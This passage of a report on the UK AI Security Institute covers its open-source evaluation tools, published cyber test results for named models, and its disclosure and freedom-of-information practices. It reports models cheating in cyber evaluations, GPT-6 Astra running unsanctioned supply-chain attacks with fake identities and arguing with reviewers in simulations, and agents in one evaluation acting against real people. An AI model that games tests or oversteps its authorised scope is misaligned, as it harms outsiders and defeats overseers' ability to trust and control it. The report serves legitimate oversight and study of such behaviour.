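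Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, covering three types of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each test ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping at that point would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

These savings are large, but they may not apply to AISI's most expensive work. The tests used public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not long agent runs. No model scored below 1%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, although Pilditch checked it separately. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

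The questions must also come in random order, and Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default. If the easy ones came first, optstop might stop with a score far too high. AISI advises evaluators to try optstop on a finished evaluation, or let it run without acting on its decisions, before they rely on it.

### Who uses the tools?

More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, according to AISI, up from just over 50 in November 2024. Inspect Evals grew from dozens of evaluations to more than 90 in September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026.

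Download figures are less useful, because automated systems often download a package again each time they run. *inspect-evals*, a page on the package-tracking site depscope, showed about 25,000 downloads a week for a version from spring 2026, but the number of people using the package is probably far smaller.

Independent evaluators provide the best evidence of adoption. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, told AISI that Inspect was "Absolutely central to METR's evaluations". METR has built its own open-source platform on top of it and contributes code. *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published in November 2024, explains why Apollo Research, a British evaluator, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial. Apollo's staff often got good answers from Inspect's developers within hours, and some features they asked for were available the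 next morning.

AISI slightly overstates Apollo's endorsement. Its June 2026 post says Apollo switched because of "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes. In the original quote, Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to add later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count adoption by safety non-profits among AISI's successes, but their source is the same AISI post.

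The United States is the clearest example of a government using the institute's tools. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that its staff worked with Inspect Scout's developers on designing features. Michael Schmatz of AISI said in support of Arcadia's appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on the one in Inspect Evals. AISI says that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

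There is less evidence about AI companies' use of Inspect. In 2024 Allaire listed "frontier labs" among its contributors but didn't name them, and AISI's June 2026 post quotes none of the big developers. Since the licence lets companies use the software without telling anyone, they may use it more than the public evidence suggests. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, borrowed from Inspect's format when it designed a system for sharing benchmark results, described in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026).

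### Who maintains the code?

Husain (2025) writes in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that J.J. Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which now develops and maintains Inspect jointly with AISI, according to the software directory API Evangelist.

Meridian also contributes to tools other than Inspect. It worked closely with AISI on Inspect Scout and hosts the documentation. AISI's *Transect* (2026), the announcement of that tool, credits Meridian's support, and Pilditch thanks Allaire for connecting optstop to Inspect. AISI's *Evals*, the official list of evaluations, includes entries from both Inspect Evals and Inspect Harbor, a Meridian package. AISI therefore relies heavily on an engineer who now runs an outside organisation. It is unclear whether AISI pays Meridian for this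 work.

A different team maintains Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact managed it under contract to AISI from January 2025, using part-time engineers, several of them in Australia. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains it now. The collection's head of technology, who signs himself Jay, mentioned in an Effective Altruism Forum comment that Arcadia's team was restructuring, so Generality Labs may well be the same people under a new name.

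In 2025 the Arcadia team asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff under its contract, up from one and a half. Because of budget limits and a new requirement to cover VAT, it got enough for 1.2. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to meet its response targets most of the time, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

Private donors filled the gap by giving Arcadia the $50,000 it requested on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. One of them was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which depends on the software. He and another donor, Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over.

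AISI's contract for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000. At that rate, a full year would cost about 0.3% of the annual funding that AISI reports. Both CAISI and AISI were using this code, in some cases to prepare for pre-deployment testing. An institute of AISI's size could surely have paid for another two engineers, so the shortage seems to be due more to its priorities than to a lack of money.

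Changes of department seem to matter less. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 but still released optstop in August and Transect in October. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a new version of Inspect dated 7 November. The code for Inspect and optstop is in a GitHub account named UKGovernmentBEIS after the business department that the government abolished in February 2023, before AISI existed.

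If AISI stopped developing Inspect, the MIT licence would let anyone copy the code and continue the work. Meridian would be the obvious candidate, since its founder knows the software better than anyone. But somebody would still have to pay for the work, and users would have to agree on which copy to follow. Smaller tools are more vulnerable. Pilditch is the sole author of the optstop paper, and if he left AISI, it might be hard to find someone else to maintain the software.

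### Are the tools worth releasing?

The clearest benefit is the shared approach to testing that Hogarth wanted. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its evaluations for partners who used other software. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at AISI, wrote that bug reports and requests from Inspect Evals users had also been very useful in guiding Inspect's development.

The effect on recruitment is harder to establish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay, but they don't attribute this to its software. People have also left AISI, including Jay Bailey, a founding member who became Arcadia's technical lead. Public tools do let engineers show their work to future employers, which few civil service jobs allow.

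Relying on one framework also has drawbacks. Apollo worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks converting old tests. It switched anyway, expecting the developers to maintain Inspect "for at least a few years".

Shared code can also spread mistakes. If AISI and CAISI both ran Cybench from Inspect Evals and got the same score, this would partly be because they had used the same code. A fault in that code would mislead both governments, and the matching scores would make the result look more reliable than it was. An update to a widely used Hugging Face library has already stopped some evaluations from working. That fault was obvious, but one that only changed the scores might go unnoticed for months.

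The tools could also help people with harmful aims. For example, someone training a model to hack could use the cyber tests in Inspect Evals to measure its progress. But benchmarks such as Cybench were already public, so AISI has made them easier to run without revealing anything new. There seems to be no documented case of anyone using AISI's tools to cause harm.

A more likely problem is that AI companies will train their models on the tests. Jay suggests that anyone publishing an evaluation first ask "Would I be okay if frontier AI companies trained on this". He thinks the answer might be yes for a test of moral reasoning, since a model trained on it might behave better, but might be no for a test of advanced mathematics.

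The Engineering Playbook carries a risk because it describes how AISI isolates dangerous tests. Within months of releasing it, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and then changed its security. No public evidence shows that the Playbook contributed to the incident, but an organisation that copied AISI's set-up in June would need to find out which of the later changes it should also make.

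## What test results does the institute publish about named AI models?

AISI now publishes detailed test results for named AI models, in several cases within a month of the model's release. For most of its first two years, it either kept the models anonymous or pooled their scores.

### From anonymous scores to named models

AISI set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It promised to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It also said that the tests weren't comprehensive, that it would not declare any system "safe", and that it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

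The phrase "a select portion" gives AISI a lot of freedom. The policy lists what AISI will leave out but doesn't commit it to publishing everything else, so AISI could still withhold a harmless result that contains no commercial secrets.

The same document included some early results but didn't name the models tested. In one experiment, researchers described teenagers to a language model and asked it for career advice. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In another project, with the company Faculty AI, AISI found that users could get past models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting.

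AISI (2024) reported in May on five language models already in public use, again without naming them. The tests covered the models' hacking, chemical, biological and agent abilities and the strength of their safeguards. In October, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* referred to published results on four models, apparently from the same exercise. Because the models are unnamed, outsiders can't tell which number is right.

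Leaving the models unnamed suited a new institute that needed the companies' cooperation. Ministers could still learn from the results what models in general could do, but a hospital could not use them to choose between two chatbots.

The table shows how this changed. It relies mainly on the AI Security Institute's blog index.

| Date | What AISI published | Models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Evaluation policy with early results | Unnamed |
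| May 2024 | Tests of hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards | Five, unnamed |
| 19 November 2024 | Joint report with the American institute | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 18 December 2024 | Joint report with the American institute | OpenAI's o1 |
| 26 November 2025 | Tests of whether models act against their users' wishes | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 |
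| 18 December 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report | Mostly pooled |
| April to December 2026 | At least seven posts | Named in the title or summary |

The two joint reports of 2024 named the models tested, but the blog's titles and summaries for 2025 do so for only one set of tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of evaluations, went back to general findings. AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. It also found that, for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model (trick it into answering requests it should refuse) as another released six months apart from it. AISI's summary of this finding names neither model, although the names would be useful to a company deciding which one to build on.

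The government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says AISI was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before release. It calls AI "central to the government's mission of national renewal", but warns that the tests were run under controlled conditions, not in real-world use.

The seven posts from 2026 include the joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and one about a model involved in AISI's own testing incident. The count is probably too low, because a post can name models in its text but not in its title or summary.

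### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people disagreed about how large an advance in hacking it was. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, governments wanted independent verification, and AISI had early access to the model. AISI also had results from similar tests going back to 2023 for comparison. A report that didn't name the model would probably not have settled the disagreement. AISI published its results on 13 April.

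One of the two parts of the tests was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts. No model could complete any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, though, while a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many computers.

For the second part, AISI used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

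With three successes in only ten attempts, the model's true success rate on this range could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also includes the failed attempts.

AISI noted that nobody was defending the network and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

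Some of these results were out of date within weeks. In May the AI Security Institute reported on a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. Anyone who quotes an AISI result therefore needs to know the model's version as well as its name.

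Scores from different posts don't always match either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's next report, on an OpenAI model. In that report, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview had scored 73% in April. AISI may have changed the set of puzzles or repeated the runs. Either would be reasonable, but it makes comparisons within one chart more reliable than comparisons across posts.

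### Cheating in the hacking tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI's Red Team reported finding cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove.

This report was awkward for AISI as well as for the companies. Cheating can inflate a score, so the finding casts some doubt on scores AISI had already published, unless AISI had checked those runs and removed the cheats. A model that ignores the intended rules of a test may also ignore other instructions. Unlike the three other cases described here, the post wasn't tied to a product launch. AISI apparently published it because other evaluators needed to know.

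### GPT-6 Astra attacks targets nobody gave it

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Models had already done this in several real incidents, including the one described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run in Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the outside world. When Astra ran a command or sent someone a message, another model made up the response, so the tests could not cause real harm. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, were off because the institute wanted to measure what Astra would attempt if nothing stopped it.

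In UK AISI simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people's systems depend on. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra typically created fake identities to submit its code to a software project. In some runs, it argued with reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

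Clearer instructions made the behaviour much less common. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger it and told the model plainly that anything not listed was not allowed. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), a drop far too large to be chance. A company that gives its agents precise instructions would still have to expect occasional violations.

The set-up may partly explain the attacks. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated message always told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written the message. A person would presumably have refused. AISI also acknowledged that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation, which could have made it more willing to attack if it thought nobody could get hurt, or less willing if it thought someone was watching.

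OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". AISI found that Astra went outside its scope more than four times as often as Sol. Both could be true, because OpenAI relied on other tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a customer who read only OpenAI's overview would have had the wrong idea about how Astra might behave in a hacking exercise.

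AISI published its post and a 32-page report on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had already discussed independent tests that revealed "scope violations" on 4 September. These were presumably AISI's tests. If so, the basic finding became public at the launch, and only the full numbers and methods came later.

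### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder range and spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find, and it followed much of the standard advice on defending a network. A model could get through only by finding a weakness the builders had missed.

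Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are much less likely to be luck than the three out of ten in April. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded only three times in four, it would have had about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

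The test was still easier for the models than attacking a real company would be. AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the product. No defenders were responding to the attack. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. To its credit, AISI disclosed this mistake, which weakens its most striking result of the year.

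AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI went a little further than reporting a measurement when it agreed with OpenAI that the models were dangerous, although it has said since 2024 that it doesn't aim to call any system safe.

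The dates of AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra offer rare evidence of how quickly it can publish. AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and AISI published the results on 1 December. A link in AISI's post points to a draft in the government's internal files, and the number in the file name, 231126, probably means 23 November. If so, AISI had a draft about ten days after the tests and published it eight days later. That period must have included any clearance the post needed, so approval for a sensitive result about a named American product can be quick.

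The web page for AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team and names no individuals. In May 2024, AISI credited its first set of results to "Technical staff". Collective authorship may protect employees from unwanted attention, but it helps a researcher's career less than a signed paper does.

### What developers see before publication

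AISI gets early access to models through voluntary arrangements. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. It doesn't seem to have published the terms on which any of these companies lets it test unreleased models, so outsiders can't check whether a developer may read a draft, correct it, or ask AISI to delay it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, but that statement doesn't commit it to letting the agencies publish what they find.

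The best public guide to the terms is AISI's October 2024 account of what an evaluator needs. AISI wanted both the public version of each model and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further and talk regularly to the company's own testers. OpenAI has agreed to at least some of this, since its classifiers were off for the Astra tests.

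AISI aims to report test results to companies before they release a model, which is sensible because they may still have time to fix a problem. This also gives them a chance to prepare their own account, and a system card can reach the public before AISI's post does. If AISI never publishes a post, the system card, written by the developer, may be the only public record of a test. AISI doesn't seem to publish a list of its tests, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

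AISI asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests, so that they can't train on the questions. It wants to share enough for companies to trust the results "without revealing our full testing methodology", so a company that wanted to dispute a finding might lack some of the details it would need.

Before AISI starts testing a model, it writes and approves a draft report that includes the methods, the scoring and the headline statements it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers can comment at that stage. AISI says it does this for quality and speed, and the practice probably helps explain how it could publish on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. It should also make findings harder to soften, because staff would notice if a headline they had already agreed became milder after a call from the developer. But the drafts are internal, so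 nobody outside can compare them with the published versions.

AISI called itself "an independent evaluator" in February 2024. In October it wrote that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because of their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and also described evaluators as a "constructive partner" to developers. AISI is independent in that it is part of the government and designs its own tests, but it is much less independent in choosing what to test, at least before release, because a company can decline.

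### Does voluntary access soften the results?

AISI's results from 2026 are fairly good evidence that it doesn't go easy on the companies it relies on for access, at least in what it publishes. Some of the results are stronger evidence than others.

A company may not mind a report that its model is very good at hacking. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", and AISI agreed. Such a result can even serve as advertising to companies that might buy the model to find flaws in their own systems. The Zero Energy results, and probably the Mythos Preview ones, are therefore weak evidence about whether AISI is willing to annoy a developer.

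The September report on Astra is much stronger evidence. It covered how the model behaved, found it worse than its predecessor, and was hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the new model was better at staying within its limits. AISI put the finding in the headline. It also published at a bad time for itself, in the same month as reports that it had lost access to new American models.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have retaliated for the critical report. Six weeks later, AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. One case can't show that criticism never has consequences, and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, since it needed governments to believe that it was handling a dangerous model responsibly. Still, if the fear of losing access were well founded, OpenAI would probably have withdrawn access around then.

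The institute could also soften its results by not publishing them, but there is much less public evidence about this. AISI said in a progress report on 5 February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. It published its first report on such a test more than nine months later, on 19 November. In October it had referred to "several pre-deployment tests" without giving the number, the models or the results. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute compared new results with "internal evaluations" from 2025, another sign that it does more testing than it reports at the time.

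AISI may have had good reasons for holding back any of these, such as security or commercial confidentiality. But a reader can't tell whether AISI withheld a test for a good reason, withheld it to spare a company embarrassment, or never ran it.

The posts from 2026 that name a model in their title or summary cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers, but none from Google, Microsoft or Meta, although Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have agreements with AISI. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI access, and AISI then published detailed reports on their products. AISI wrote in December that it expected to test other laboratories' models. Until it publishes those results, the companies that cooperated most visibly will also have the most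 public criticism from AISI, which gives the others little reason to do the same.

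## What does the institute withhold, and can outsiders make it disclose more?

When the government founded AISI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". But in its May 2025 research agenda, AISI wrote that because its work is sensitive, "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". Outsiders who want more can make a freedom of information (FOI) request, a legal demand for information that a public body holds, or ask an MP to raise the matter in Parliament. Neither route seems to have produced an unpublished test result.

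### Four reasons for withholding

AISI and its ministers give four main reasons for withholding information: national security, companies' commercial secrets, the risk of helping someone cause harm, and the need to protect the tests. Each is a good reason to withhold part of a finding, but seldom all of it.

National security is the reason outsiders find hardest to question. Kyle told MPs in 2025 that AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on whether models could help someone misuse science. AISI's research agenda leaves out the details of that subject. A hostile state could use those details to learn which attacks Britain fears most and how well prepared it is. This risk justifies hiding the scenarios and anything an intelligence agency contributed, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the overall result. In February 2024 AISI reported worrying progress without revealing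 any of its test questions. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

Commercial secrecy mostly covers the identities of the models AISI tests. In April 2024 Donelan told MPs that this was "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). When AISI published results for five models the next month, it called them red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The argument for secrecy is strong before a launch and covers the results too, because competitors would like to know what a rival is about to sell. After the launch they can test the model themselves, and only its design and whatever its developer told AISI in confidence remain secret. The five models were already in public use, so withholding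 their names probably protected developers' reputations more than commercial secrets.

The third reason is information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm if published. AISI's 2024 policy probably covers these with the word "sensitive". In its research on crime, AISI withheld only the details. It worked with government partners to write requests for help with various crimes, reworded them to make a large dataset, and ran them on several models. Another model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The research agenda describes these steps but prints only one request, about embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors.

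Sometimes the result itself is hazardous. If AISI announced that a particular model reliably helps with a particular crime, it would be telling criminals which model to use. Delaying such a result while the developer fixes the problem makes sense, but never publishing it would leave the model's other users unaware of the problem.

Finally, AISI keeps its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", since developers could train their models on published questions. In May 2024, it tested models on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions and reported that several did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The risk of manipulation justifies hiding the questions and answers, but not the score or a general description of the test. Once AISI retires a test, that risk no longer applies, and releasing the questions that aren't dangerous in themselves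 would let outsiders check past results.

All four reasons could apply to a single biology test. AISI and ministers rarely say which one they are relying on, so outsiders can't easily tell whether that reason covers what AISI withheld.

### Publishing part of a result

AISI can publish a finding in full, publish a summary, share the finding only with other governments or the developer, or keep it to itself. The AISI trends report, for example, is a summary that pools two years of tests. AISI's research agenda lists the rest of the British government, the American government and "national security partners" as its main audiences for research findings.

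AISI can report the same study differently to different readers. If it finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer needs the full transcripts immediately. Security officials need an assessment of how much the answers would help an attacker, and a minister needs about a page. The public might get one sentence months later. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous finding, but outsiders wouldn't notice if AISI never published that sentence.

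The most detailed public scheme for such decisions is in Thurnherr (2025), *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*. It covers what the British and American institutes should tell their counterparts in other countries. When information would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it might contain sensitive proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. Under this scheme, if both answers are clearly no, the institutes should share the information. If either is yes, they should not share it with all their counterparts for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. Less certain cases should be decided individually.

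| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; forecasts and risk estimates; detailed test methods; test results, once the model is on sale |
| Don't share with the whole network for now | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; companies' reports of cyber incidents; model weights and other proprietary information |

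Detailed methods are in the middle group because a criminal could use evaluators' techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr also warns that leaked results could point attackers towards ideas they hadn't considered. But when institutes share their work, they avoid duplicating it, and companies don't have to meet different expectations in every country. However, if every institute copies the same methods, nobody is left to catch the mistakes in them.

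The scheme covers sharing with officials, so a version for the public would presumably have to be stricter. But AISI is in one respect more open than the scheme proposes, because it now posts its results on released models online and names the models. Thurnherr was unsure whether the institutes should share such results even with each other, partly because developers might object.

The scheme also gives a company's secrets as much weight as national security, because a yes to either question is enough to stop general sharing. That suits an institute that depends on developers' goodwill. Thurnherr accepts that goodwill would matter less if institutes could compel companies to cooperate. Thurnherr also accepts that the categories are too broad. "Test results", for example, covers both a single score and a log of every command a model ran.

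### Telling a company about a flaw

Graded disclosure is most familiar in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post about adapting this practice to AI safeguards, the defences meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

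The AI Security Institute (AISI) already reports safeguard flaws to developers in private. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists who look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help strengthen them. Both companies have published their own accounts of the work.

It is harder to say when publishing the details becomes safe for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards than for an ordinary software bug. A software bug usually has a definite fix, and publishing the details afterwards does little harm to people who have installed the fix. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards may exploit a general tendency of language models, so the developer might block one wording and leave many others, and the same trick might work on a rival's model. If the model is open-weight, nobody can update the copies people have already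 downloaded.

AISI has compromised by publishing the general finding that every system it tested had weak points in its safeguards, while keeping the techniques private. The finding is enough to warn a business not to rely on safeguards alone.

Many security researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. This stops a company from stalling indefinitely. AISI doesn't seem to have committed to such a deadline, and one would be hard to enforce because a company could respond by withdrawing access. But AISI could safely set a deadline for disclosing that a named model had a serious weakness, without saying how to exploit it.

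### What the Freedom of Information Act covers

Anyone may make a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, from any country and without giving a reason. The public body normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and either supply it or name an exemption. AISI is part of a department, so requests about it went to DSIT until July 2026 and now go to the Cabinet Office. These are the exemptions most likely to matter:

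| Section | What it protects | Public interest test? | Possible use for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A | Continuing research that will lead to a published report | Yes | Data from an unfinished study |
| 23 | Information from or about the intelligence agencies | No | Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| 24 | National security | Yes | Tests of whether a model helps with weapons |
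| 35 | The making of government policy | Yes | Briefings for ministers |
| 36 | Frank advice and the effective conduct of public affairs | Yes | Emails arguing over a draft |
| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Not in the Act | A developer's description of its safeguards |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | Scores for an unreleased model |

Where the public interest test applies, the department must disclose the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater, so it must disclose if the two interests are equal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this duty when it used section 35 to refuse a request about policy still in development. Section 41 has no such test, but courts recognise a public interest defence to breach of confidence, which has a similar but weaker effect.

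The research exemption suits AISI best because the department must intend to publish a report, but the report need not include the figures requested. The department must also show that early disclosure would do harm, for instance to the study itself. The exemption no longer applies once AISI abandons a study or finishes it with no plan to report. People who suspect that AISI has suppressed results have a better chance if they ask about completed or cancelled work than about work in progress.

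Section 41 is also limited to information that AISI obtained from someone else. A company's technical documents would qualify, but a score that AISI measured itself fits less easily. To withhold such a score, the department would more likely rely on section 43, which would require it to weigh the public interest.

To withhold a document under section 36, a government department needs a minister, acting as the "qualified person", to give the opinion that disclosure would harm frank discussion or the conduct of public affairs. The department must then apply the public interest test. If someone complains, the Information Commissioner considers whether the minister's opinion is reasonable, not whether it is right. For statistical information, which might include a table of test scores, the department has to prove the harm without relying on that opinion. By contrast, the Civil Service Management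 Code doesn't require a minister's involvement before AISI publishes a paper.

### What requests have produced

Most published information requests about AISI concern administration. On 19 September 2024 the institute announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco. The next day someone asked who was invited, how AISI had chosen them and what it would cost. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) came a week later. The department said the guests were mainly staff of companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments, and that most would pay their own way. It hadn't set a budget for AISI's attendance, and it withheld the invitees' names as personal data.

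The requester had offered to accept the names of organisations instead, which aren't personal data, but the reply did not list them either. The requester then complained that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had missed parts of the request. According to DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024), the second reply, nine days later, ended with "Information disclosed", so asking again evidently helped.

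There seems to be no published ruling on a request for AISI's test results or its correspondence with developers. The nearest parallel is *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), in which the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that sections 35 and 41 allowed the Home Office to withhold its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. This is discouraging for anyone seeking an AI test report, but the Home Office was evaluating tools for its own use. AISI tests other people's products and doesn't make policy, so section 35 would fit its results less well.

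Rulings about DSIT, AISI's former parent department, show the same pattern. In December 2025 the Commissioner let DSIT use sections 36 and 43 to withhold material about ministers' meetings with Amazon, as the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) records. DSIT had already released some of the material. A month earlier, the Commissioner rejected a complaint about DSIT's use of the national security exemption for information connected with the 2024 general election. The complainant still got more of the information, because DSIT released it during the investigation, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

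In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the Commissioner found that DSIT had also missed the time limit of 20 working days for answering a request, and gave it another 30 calendar days to answer. A requester could wait months before getting a refusal they can appeal.

Departments sometimes refuse even to name an AI product. Officials declined, partly on commercial grounds, to tell a trade magazine which AI program was helping to analyse submissions to the Strategic Defence Review (Army Technology, *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed but is segregated from networks*). The Cabinet Office could likewise refuse to list the models AISI has tested, or to confirm that it holds results for a particular model.

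Given these cases, a request for AISI's results on an unreleased model would almost certainly fail. A request made six months after launch would have a better chance, particularly if it were limited to headline scores. AISI has published such scores for several other models, so the department would struggle to argue that releasing them is always harmful.

### Questions in Parliament

MPs have repeatedly asked which models AISI tests. Donelan's refusal in April 2024 was a reply to Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, who had asked whether developers had given AISI the access they agreed to at Bletchley Park. In May his committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made the changes AISI requested. The committee also asked it to name any developer that had refused access and explain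 why, Computer Weekly reported.

The government's reply, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report*, came out in January 2025, after a change of government. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary, the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Ministers promised to give AISI a statutory footing, but MPs were still complaining about its lack of legal powers in November 2026.

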